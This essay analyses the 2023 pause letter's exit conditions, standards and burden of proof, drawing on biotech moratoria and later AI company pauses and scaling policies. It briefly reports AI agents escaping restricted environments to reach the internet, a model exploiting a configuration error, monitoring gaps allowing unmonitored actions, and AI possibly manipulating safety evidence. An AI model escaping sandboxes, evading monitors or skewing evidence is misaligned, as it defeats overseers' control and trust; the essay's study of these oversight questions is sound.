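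In the comments on the post, Alexis Hunt proposed 18 months instead. Hunt argued that governments needed enough time to write a coherent response, but not so much that they could let it drag on. If the pause were too short, they would miss the deadline and have to extend it, "and once you extend it once, why not again?" Another commenter, Henry Kautz, considered it wishful thinking that a government moratorium would stop at six months. He predicted that AI research in the United States and Europe would lose years of funding while China carried on.

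Aaronson's question about resuming contains two tests, whether scaling up is safe and whether pausing has become riskier than continuing. A laboratory could meet the second without showing that its system is safe. The confidence clause resembles the first test and does not mention the harm that waiting might do. The drafters seem to have thought this harm would be small, since their letter ends by inviting society to enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already has. That was plausible for the first few months. A pause that lasted for years would delay any benefits of the next systems and, if some country refused to join, give that country a growing lead.

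Defenders of the letter have at least two answers to the question of when we would know. They can say that training may resume once outside auditors confirm that a laboratory follows the protocols. That replaces an open-ended worry with something people can check, although somebody must still decide what the protocols should contain. Or they can follow Hunt, who would resume once there was a regulatory framework for the known dangers and called it "utterly incoherent" to insist on knowing every unknown danger first. Either answer keeps precaution from applying forever, but only by accepting some remaining risk.

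Aaronson thought the most consistent reply came from people who found the letter too mild. On the day the letter reached the wider public, *TIME* published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who had warned for some twenty years that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He argued that the halt on large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions, because nobody would survive a mistake with advanced AI to learn from it and try again, as people normally do.

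Yudkowsky used "indefinite" to mean that the halt would have no fixed end date, though it could still end. In Aaronson's summary, it would last until researchers solved the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky's camp would end the halt only when they understood AI systems deeply enough to explain mathematically why the systems would do nothing bad. He granted that the camp's conclusions followed from its premises, but he did not share its position because he saw too many gaps in the account of how the next training run would lead to human extinction.

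Because Yudkowsky's exit condition is a state of knowledge, he does not need to defend any particular number of months. But nobody knows whether researchers will reach that state in five years or in fifty, so a government that agreed to the halt could not know how long it would last. FLI avoided this problem by specifying six months and leaving the rest open, which let people who wanted a short break sign the same letter as people who wanted a halt until safety was assured.

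### How earlier moratoria ended

Two of the four precedents in the letter's footnote, human cloning and eugenics, don't help in understanding the exit condition. Countries that ban human cloning are not waiting for a finding that would allow it. The other two, gain-of-function research and human germline modification, are more useful, as is the halt to recombinant DNA work that FLI cited in its FAQ.

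Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into a human gut bacterium, but he postponed the experiment when colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974, before anyone had come to harm, a National Academy of Sciences committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer certain experiments, mainly those that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance and those that used DNA from animal viruses.

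The committee said the deferral should last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and relied mostly on the second condition. They still knew little about whether the molecules were dangerous, but they agreed that most of the work could go ahead in laboratories with suitable barriers, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They continued to defer the riskiest experiments. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned this approach into binding guidelines for the scientists it funded.

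FLI's short account of this episode in the FAQ does not mention that 23 months passed between the committee's request and the NIH guidelines.

Gain-of-function experiments have caused two suspensions. In 2011, two research teams revealed that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, after a public outcry, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause to give governments and scientists time to discuss the work. The pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the same researchers declared it over in countries that had settled their rules, and asked colleagues elsewhere, including those with American funding, to keep waiting. This is the nearest precedent for the letter's six months. The scientists chose a short fixed term and extended it because the rules were not ready.

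The United States government imposed the later suspension in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It set no end date, and funding would resume when a public review had led to a new policy. The NIH lifted the pause more than three years later, in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework under which experts would review such projects before the government funded them. Officials then had a way to decide which experiments to fund, though they had not found that the experiments were safe.

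Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that any resulting children can pass the change on to their descendants. Many countries prohibit it by law, but no single moratorium covers the world. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to edit the germline in patients until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad consensus in society that the proposed use was appropriate. That month, Congress attached a clause to the FDA's annual budget that stops the agency from considering trials involving edited embryos. The clause lapses with each budget unless Congress renews it, as it has in later years, and Congress can renew it or let it lapse without any scientific finding.

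In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Four months later, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, Berg among them, proposed a global moratorium in the journal *Nature*. They suggested that no country should allow clinical use of germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it first gave public notice, consulted internationally for a couple of years, evaluated whether the use was justified and established that its society broadly agreed. Laboratory research that did not lead to a pregnancy could continue throughout. Governments did not adopt the plan.

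The *Nature* proposal shows how the AI letter might have combined its six-month term with its confidence clause. The proposal's blanket ban ends on a known date, after which each application needs its own justification. The moratorium can end without anyone establishing that germline editing in general is safe, and its end does not authorize anyone to proceed.

Both of the suspensions in which government officials wrote the final rules ended because the responsible bodies had adopted rules for the research, although no one had proved it safe. This history supports the letter's use of protocols as its exit condition, and counts against continuing the pause until people are confident about effects they cannot yet observe. It also makes six months look much too short. The flu researchers were eager to return to work and still took six times as long as they had planned, although AI laboratories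 might work faster if their business depended on it.

### What FLI and the developers have done since

FLI's next major appeal, published on 22 October 2025, also set an exit condition. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. According to FLI's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban should stay until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement sets no minimum term for the ban, and a signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that, unlike the 2023 letter, it did not call for a temporary pause.

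The two conditions in the 2025 statement closely resemble those of the 2015 summit on gene editing, which also required a scientific judgement and public agreement. They improve on the 2023 letter by stating outright that the ban continues until both are met, and by replacing the unexplained "we" of the letter's confidence clause with scientists and the public. People who signed the 2025 statement knew that the ban might last for decades, while those who signed the 2023 letter could reasonably have doubted that the pause might last that long.

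It would still be hard to know when to lift the ban. Nobody has said how many scientists make a broad consensus, or how they could reach one about systems the ban forbids anyone to build. Public support is easier to measure. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports FLI polling in which 64% of respondents agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. But FLI did not specify what majority would count as strong buy-in, or in which countries.

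AI companies have begun to pause on their own terms. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August 2026, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It had also told its staff to pause an affected activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was a false alarm. In September, OpenAI suspended the training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (September 2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This is almost the letter's condition, except that OpenAI, rather than the letter's "we", must be confident.

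OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, and disclosed this on 23 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

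OpenAI had not found any route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may exist. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year and found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

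OpenAI's pause was much narrower than the one in the letter: it followed a specific failure, involved one company and lasted less than two weeks. A company may well be the best judge of when it has repaired its own systems, but it is a poor judge of whether its next model should exist, since it stands to profit from that model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted that his proposal did not commit the companies to stop. OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, five days before he made it.

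Anthropic announced a pause of its own on 30 November 2026. Amodei wrote that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by "at least six weeks", from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard than it could then meet.

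Like FLI, Anthropic gave a minimum term, but it also said what would happen at the end of it. WPXI reported that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or could observe the new one, and that Anthropic alone would decide what "satisfied" meant. The post accepted that some delay had taken place, because Anthropic had disclosed it to investors in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

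## The standard of proof for safety

If a pause ends when somebody is satisfied that a system is safe, its strictness depends on the evidence that person requires. Anthropic left the amount of evidence to its own judgement. The Future of Life Institute's letter describes the required evidence in four ways, and a system could meet some of them but not others.

### Ranking the letter's standards

The easiest condition to meet is that a system's risks be "manageable". A manageable risk can still lead to harm, as long as someone can contain or repair that harm. A system that does nothing useful could also meet this condition.

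The confidence clause also requires a system's effects to be "positive", which is a test of net benefit, so a harmless system could still fail it. A model that writes mediocre advertising copy, hurts nobody and uses as much electricity as a small town has manageable risks, but its effects are probably not positive. A model that helps doctors save thousands of patients but misleads them about a few might pass. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, but they have trial results for a particular illness. The letter raises concerns about jobs, propaganda and control of civilisation, so a laboratory would have to add up a system's effects on a whole society, which nobody can measure before release.

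The letter also requires confidence to be "well justified", which rules out hunches but sets no level. Confidence must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects", so the required level rises with the stakes, with no limit short of certainty. The reasonable-doubt clause sets a high but fixed level of confidence that systems are "safe", a word the letter does not define. The clause does not require them to be beneficial.

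For an ordinary product, manageable risk is the loosest of these standards, followed by positive effects and then safety beyond a reasonable doubt. The demand that confidence rise with a system's potential effects has no fixed place in this order, because it is weak for a minor system but may be stricter than the criminal standard of proof for one that could cause a catastrophe.

### The precedent in the footnote

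The drafters evidently expected the reasonable-doubt clause to look extreme, because they added a footnote claiming "ample legal precedent" for it. The footnote's only example is the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. According to the footnote, these principles "require" that AI systems do not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

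The example, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), says what AI systems "should" do. Like other OECD recommendations, it is a political commitment and is not legally binding, so it is not a legal precedent in the usual sense.

It also sets a lower standard than the sentence it is meant to support, because a rule against unreasonable risk allows reasonable risk. The OECD's commentary on the principle, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, explains that consumer protection law already identifies which safety risks are unreasonable, and leaves governments to decide how far that law applies to AI. The commentary also recognises that protecting people has costs.

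A case about lawnmowers shows what the phrase means in American consumer law. In the 1970s, the blades of walk-behind mowers injured about 77,000 people a year in the United States, and some 9,900 of them lost a finger or toe. The Consumer Product Safety Commission responded with a safety standard that required, among other things, the blade to stop within three seconds of the user letting go. Manufacturers challenged the standard, and in *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, weighed the severity and likelihood of injury against the harm that regulation would do to manufacturers and consumers. The judges struck out a rule about protecting feet at the chute where the grass comes out, because the Commission had to show that the risk was real rather than speculative, and a study of 36 foot injuries had found only one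 there.

Mowers that meet the Commission's standard pose no unreasonable risk in the legal sense, but they will still injure some people, so nobody could call them safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

The drafters could have found some support in the same judgment. The Fifth Circuit said that even a very remote chance of an extremely severe injury might be unreasonable if a rule could reduce it effectively without unduly raising the product's price or reducing its availability or usefulness. Human extinction would be such an injury, but a pause makes the product unavailable, which the court's test counts against a rule. The OECD principle also accepts that some AI risks call for a higher standard of prevention than others, so it would have been a better footnote to the confidence clause, which sets a higher standard as the stakes rise.

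### Reasonable doubt in a forecast

*In re Winship* (1970) reached the U.S. Supreme Court after a New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had committed larceny, on evidence that made his guilt only more likely than not. The justices held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal trials, and that juveniles are entitled to it too. Justice Harlan explained in a separate opinion that society considers it "far worse" to convict an innocent man than to let a guilty one go free. The same reasoning supports the letter if releasing a dangerous system is far worse than holding back a safe one.

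Lawyers disagree about how much certainty the standard requires, and most American jurisdictions forbid judges from giving jurors a number. *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* (Hartsough, Ginther et al., 2025) reports that legal scholars typically put the threshold at 90% and that judges' estimates are close to that. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), an economics paper on AI regulation, puts it above 99%.

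Laypeople apply "beyond a reasonable doubt" less strictly, especially outside a courtroom. Hartsough and colleagues gave 5,468 people online a short story with evidence of varying strength and asked for a yes-or-no decision. Among participants told to decide beyond a reasonable doubt, half said yes when the evidence reached about 83% in criminal stories, but 66% was enough in stories about subjects such as medicine and finance. None of the participants was judging a technology that might kill everyone, so these figures don't show what the letter's signatories understood by the phrase, but they make it unsafe to assume that all the signatories had 99% in mind.

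Applying the standard to the future changes it further. A jury decides whether something happened, and good evidence, such as fingerprints or witnesses, can remove almost all its doubt. A laboratory that claims its next model will be safe is predicting an outcome that depends partly on what other people do with the model. Even very good evidence may only give the laboratory a reliable estimate of the risk, such as a one in fifty chance of disaster.

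*Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) examines this difficulty in courts that detain people they think will commit crimes. Some American detention rules require a court to find beyond a reasonable doubt that a person is "likely" to do substantial harm. These rules set one standard for how probable the harm must be and another for how sure the court must be of that probability. Critics call this a sleight of hand, because "beyond a reasonable doubt" applies only to confidence in the prediction, while the risk itself may be modest.

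The reasonable-doubt clause could mean that the chance of harm must be tiny, or that we must be almost certain the chance is below some acceptable level, which the letter does not specify. If that level were 10%, a laboratory could satisfy the second reading by proving conclusively that its model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which the drafters surely did not intend.

The clause also covers every system that follows the protocols. If 100 systems each had an independent 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be about 37%. Criminal courts also make mistakes over many trials, but one wrongful conviction does not harm the other defendants, whereas one unsafe AI system could harm everyone.

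### How high the standard should be

Decision theory offers a way to set the standard. Let *p* be the probability that a system is safe. Let *B* be the gain from proceeding if it is safe, and *L* the loss from proceeding if it is not. Not proceeding counts as zero. The expected value of proceeding is then *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

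*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

| Loss if the system is unsafe | Probability of safety needed | Tolerable chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 9*B* | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 99*B* | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000*B* | about 0.9999 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Jellema explains that the American legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same formula to criminal trials in 1967. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 91%. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of a hundred to one, which raises the threshold to 99%.

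Ordinary expected-value reasoning justifies a standard of proof that rises with the stakes, without any special theory of precaution, whenever the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain. James Koppel, the signatory who thought a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough to stop, was in effect treating the loss as at least 99 times as large as the gain.

The formula also shows that the reasonable-doubt clause can be too lenient. If the loss would be 10,000 times the gain and a system is 99% likely to be safe, proceeding has an expected value of about −99*B*, even though the system is safe beyond a reasonable doubt by most interpretations. The letter's most severe phrase is therefore too weak for the disasters its drafters feared most, and only the confidence clause is strict enough.

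But the letter's confidence clause is also flawed, because it requires confidence to increase with a system's potential "effects", which include the good ones. If *L* and *B* both grow tenfold, the threshold doesn't change, so a system that could do ten times as much good and ten times as much harm as its predecessor needs no more certainty. Read literally, the clause would also require more proof from a laboratory just because its model might cure more diseases.

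The drafters could reply that the value of gains rarely grows as fast as the harm of losses. People who are already comfortable value further gains less, and few would accept an even chance of doubling their wealth or losing everything. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a society that waits can still have most of the benefits later. Both replies are good when everything could be lost. They are weaker for a system that might put many people out of work while making many services cheaper, and for such systems the drafters should have written "harms" instead of "effects".

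Critics of Kaplan objected that he had counted mistaken verdicts and left out the value of correct ones. The version above includes correct decisions, because *B* and *L* are differences between proceeding and not proceeding, but its answer still depends heavily on the values put into it. Jellema reports that proposals which all treat a false conviction as ten times worse than a false acquittal produce standards from 55% to 95%, depending on how they value correct verdicts. Laudan and Saunders (2009), in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, found that even legal scholars still disagreed about these values after more than half a century of work. People disagree far more about the possible benefits and harms of advanced AI.

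Stating the standard in words instead of numbers does not help. In one study that Jellema cites, judges' answers on how probable future violence must be to justify a short detention ranged from 1% to 56%. In another, jurors reached essentially the same verdicts whether their instructions said "very likely" or "extremely likely". Similarly, a laboratory might do nothing differently when the letter calls for more confidence about a bigger model.

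### Whether anyone can supply the probability

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) moved towards a numerical standard in its October 2023 policy. Before deploying a model on the third of the policy's four levels, a laboratory would have to submit an assessment showing that the risk of major harm was below an authorised limit. FLI modelled this requirement on safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines, and required the risk estimate to allow for deliberate attacks. It did not say what the limit should be. The same document compared 17 AI proposals, of which only four, including FLI's own, set numerical bounds on risk.

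Aircraft engineers can estimate such probabilities because they have records of earlier failures and can test a part until it breaks. If the trials are independent and alike, about 30,000 of them without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A laboratory can easily put 30,000 questions to a language model, but the calculation is valid only if the test questions resemble what users and attackers will ask later, and if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. The risk of losing control of civilisation also can't be measured through repeated trials.

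Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An AI developer might argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try to cause it. The evidence for each argument was still thin in 2026. METR's tasks could not reliably measure the capabilities of the strongest models, outside reviewers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and the UK's AI Security Institute did not claim that its tests could certify a system as safe.

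Evidence of this kind may justify some confidence, but it does not yield a figure like 0.9999. According to FLI's policy, Dario Amodei put the chance of an ultimately catastrophic outcome from AI that matches human experts at 10% to 25%. He was judging the whole enterprise and not one model, but suppose we take his most optimistic figure and start by thinking a new system 90% likely to be safe. If safe systems always pass the tests and dangerous ones pass one time in ten, a pass raises the probability of safety to 98.9%. That is enough for a loss of 9*B*, but just short of what a loss of 99*B* requires. For a loss of 10,000*B*, the tests would have to miss a dangerous system no more than about once in 1,100 times. Nobody knows the real rate. Researchers can build deliberately dangerous models to measure it, but those may be easier to catch than the ones that developers produce by accident.

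For the most powerful systems, the Future of Life Institute wanted a mathematical proof that a model meets its specifications, which include "alignment with human values". This demand is stricter than the reasonable-doubt clause, and it is impossible to meet for now because nobody has written down human values in a form that a proof could use.

Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding when to act on noisy evidence, to examine what happens when the evidence does not distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones. In his model, a regulator with such evidence should block an innovation if the probability that it is harmful, multiplied by the loss from wrongly allowing it, exceeds the probability that it is harmless, multiplied by the loss from wrongly blocking it. This is the threshold above, except that *p* is now whatever people believed before any tests. Kaivanto expects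 the same result when the public stops trusting the science. Each interest group then relies on its own estimate of the losses, and society polarises.

If the possible loss is 9*B*, this may not matter much, since sensible people could agree that a modest system is more than 90% likely to be safe. If it is 10,000*B*, no test available today could justify going ahead, and the standard would amount to a ban until better methods exist. Supporters of the letter can accept that, because failing to prove a system safe does not make it safe. Opponents can reply, correctly on the evidence available in 2023, that nobody has shown the loss to be 10,000 times the gain either.

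One option is to reduce the possible loss, so that a lower probability of safety is enough. Regulators can do this with a sandbox, a closely monitored trial of limited length and scale. Kaivanto thinks that sandboxes suit particular applications of a general-purpose model but not the model itself, and the letter called for a pause in training the models themselves.

Another option is to prove something easier. A court usually cannot be sure what a person will do, but it can establish beyond a reasonable doubt that he belongs to a group with a known rate of violence, because his age, diagnosis and criminal record are matters of fact. In the same way, an auditor could be almost certain that a laboratory had followed the shared safety protocols. The reasonable-doubt clause could have achieved no more than this in 2023. Unless systems built under the protocols had a good record, compliance would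 not show that a new system was safe, and no such systems existed yet.

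## The burden of proof between developers and the public

The letter never uses the phrase "burden of proof", but it places that burden on developers, whatever level of proof it demands. No laboratory would train a system more powerful than GPT-4, and nobody would develop powerful AI until "we are confident" about it. If the evidence about a planned model were inconclusive, the company could not train it.

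### Who does what under the letter

Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and independent experts would write the safety protocols together, and "independent outside experts" would audit and oversee them. The experts would do much of the work but risk very little. If the auditors rejected the protocols, the laboratories still could not train their models, so the burden of proof lies with the laboratories.

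The letter does not carefully separate writing the protocols from auditing them, so an expert who helped write them could later audit her own work. It also does not specify who would choose or pay the auditors.

The open letter states, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Strictly, "such decisions" are the answers to the four preceding questions, such as whether to automate away all the jobs. Approving one model doesn't settle a question that large, but executives who may approve each new model themselves will gradually settle it, so the sentence should probably cover training runs too. The word "unelected" suggests that politicians should decide, although the outside experts who would oversee the protocols are also unelected.

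The letter does not say who decides that a laboratory has met its burden. Suppose two of three auditors are satisfied with a laboratory's evidence, and the third thinks the tests were too narrow. Experts disagree about new medicines too, but the FDA then decides whether the company can sell the drug. Under the letter, the laboratory could claim that "we" are confident, its critics could deny it, and nobody would have the authority to settle the matter.

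American drug law shows how much depends on what happens when a regulator does not act. From 1938, a company had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but its application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1962 Congress required the agency's approval. The company had to supply the evidence under both laws, but under the 1962 law an overworked or timid regulator held back drugs that it would once have let through. The letter's default resembles that of the 1962 law, so whoever judged the evidence could prolong the pause by doing nothing.

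The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that its "central hope" was for the competing AI companies to use the pause to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. This suggests that the companies would settle the matter among themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's sentence about tech leaders.

### FLI's answer in autumn 2023

FLI made the developers' burden of proof explicit on 30 October 2023, two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its scorecard of 17 AI proposals, published with the four-level safety policy, has a column headed "Burden of proof on developer to demonstrate safety?" A proposal earned a tick only if it required developers to provide evidence or justification of safety before both training and deployment. Seven proposals did, including FLI's own, PauseAI's, Yudkowsky's and two versions of the European Union's AI Act, but President Biden's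 executive order did not.

Another column recorded whether a proposal required outside audits. All seven proposals marked as placing the burden of proof on developers also required audits, but two others required audits without placing that burden on developers. One was a plan from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) for an international AI organisation. The other was *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper co-written by Bengio and Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the letter. Under a rule that requires only audits, a developer may be free to carry on if the audit is inconclusive.

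In the policy accompanying its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) modelled its safety approvals on the FDA's and put "the onus" on laboratories to convince government-appointed experts that their systems are safe enough. This is FLI's clearest statement of the burden of proof in 2023, and it specifies who judges the evidence, which neither the scorecard nor the letter does. Like tech executives, these experts are unelected, but they answer to elected officials.

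The developer's burden of proof grows with the level of danger. At the lowest level, a developer needs no permission. At the second, it registers the model before training and national authorities audit it before deployment, so officials gather much of the evidence. Only from the third level up does the developer itself have to convince the authorities.

The United Nations Security Council would judge the most powerful systems until governments created the international agency that FLI wanted. Each of the Council's five permanent members has a veto, so China or Russia could block an American laboratory, and the United States a Chinese one, without giving a safety reason. The Council can claim to speak for more of the world than the FDA can, but a laboratory with excellent evidence might still be blocked for diplomatic reasons.

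FLI also wanted an immediate pause on every system that fell short of these standards, while governments were still enacting them. During that time, developers would have had the burden of proof, with no government-appointed experts to judge whether they had met it.

### Companies as their own judges

Meanwhile, developers had begun to write policies in which they judged themselves. METR introduced the idea in 2023 and counts twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic was the first to adopt one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. FLI gave this policy a cross in the burden-of-proof column and complained that it allowed development to continue "as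 long as companies consider it safe".

In March 2024, Aguirre complained that even the companies that took safety seriously were "aggressively experimenting until their experiments become manifestly dangerous", and only then considering a pause. He compared this to braking when the front wheels are over the edge of a cliff. The complaint is only partly fair to Anthropic, which had promised to prepare its safeguards before a model became dangerous. But he was right that under such a policy, training continues by default until somebody inside the company finds a reason to stop.

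Anthropic later tightened this part of its policy. From October 2024, its staff had to make an "affirmative case" that a model was well short of the dangerous thresholds, instead of running a fixed set of tests. This placed a burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed, as FLI had asked, though Anthropic itself judged whether they had met it.

The current approach dates from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that explains, among other things, whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,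 which appoints some of the directors. The report needs their approval only if a major part of the case for proceeding is that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

The policy requires outside review only when a report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not assess it. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, which for now means it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's leaders also decide whether the cuts are extensive enough to require review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms, but they receive the report after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic calls this an experiment because no established organisations do this kind of review.

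In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. This helps because a company that picks its own reviewers may pick lenient ones, but the reviewers can still only advise the executives, who make the decisions.

Version 3.0 also weakened the promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewriting, concedes that the old policy gave the impression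 that Anthropic had committed to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. For the same reason, the letter called for a pause that included all key actors. The policy describes the same ideal arrangement as FLI, in which third parties would decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic will not submit to this arrangement alone, and until such third parties exist it will judge its own safety arguments.

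OpenAI has a similar arrangement. AiNews reported that under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the leadership. OpenAI added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", though it would first confirm that the situation had changed. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, it told the public that it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The company would both produce that evidence and decide when there was enough.

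| Arrangement | Who supplies the evidence | Who decides whether it is enough | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | laboratories, with independent experts | not stated | no training above GPT-4 |
| FLI's policy, third level | the laboratory | a national authority | no training or deployment |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Anthropic's staff | its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic promises delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
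| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's leadership | the leadership decides |

OpenAI has also asked for outside regulation, and it repeated the request in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Later that month, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede frontier training runs. Like the letter, this would put a burden on the developer before training, but a safety case is a more definite requirement than the confidence required in the letter.

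A safety case still needs a reviewer who can reject it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiqued a framework that OpenAI had published earlier that year. It found that OpenAI had specified federal preemption of state laws far more fully than the assessor institutions on which the framework depended. The institute concluded that most of what the regime needed to work did not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

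### Why developers should bear the burden

The argument for placing the burden on developers has three premises:

1. The developer holds most of the evidence about a system's dangers, or can obtain it most easily.
2. The developer imposes the risk on people who have not agreed to it.
3. A mistaken decision to proceed could do harm that nobody can undo.

If all three are true, the conclusion is that the developer should have to show that a system is safe enough before proceeding.

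The argument for placing the burden of proof on developers has a legal history. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen an old case against French nuclear testing in the Pacific, and the court refused. Judge Weeramantry dissented. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) explain in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that he thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof where the damage might be irreversible, because the party threatening the damage, in this case France, may hold most of the information about it. They apply the same reasoning to AI developers, who "should fully understand the threat posed by their products" before selling them.

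Weeramantry's opinion is weak legal support. He was in the minority, and in 2010 the same court held, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal lacks sufficient international support, but they find some precedents. For example, a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report scientific studies showing that dumping would not endanger people or marine life.

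The letter says that "not even their creators" can understand or predict the most advanced systems, and Aguirre repeated a year later that engineers do not know what the next generation will be able to do. This is a difficulty for the premise that developers hold the relevant knowledge, since a developer cannot hand over knowledge it doesn't have. But a developer has the model, the training records and the staff, so it can find out more than anyone else can, which is enough to justify placing the burden of proof on it.

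This advantage is smallest before training, when there is no model to examine. The premise therefore supports a burden of proof at deployment more strongly than one at training, where the letter placed it. The premise may also weaken over time. Anthropic's 2026 policy warns that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and advises assessors in that case to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

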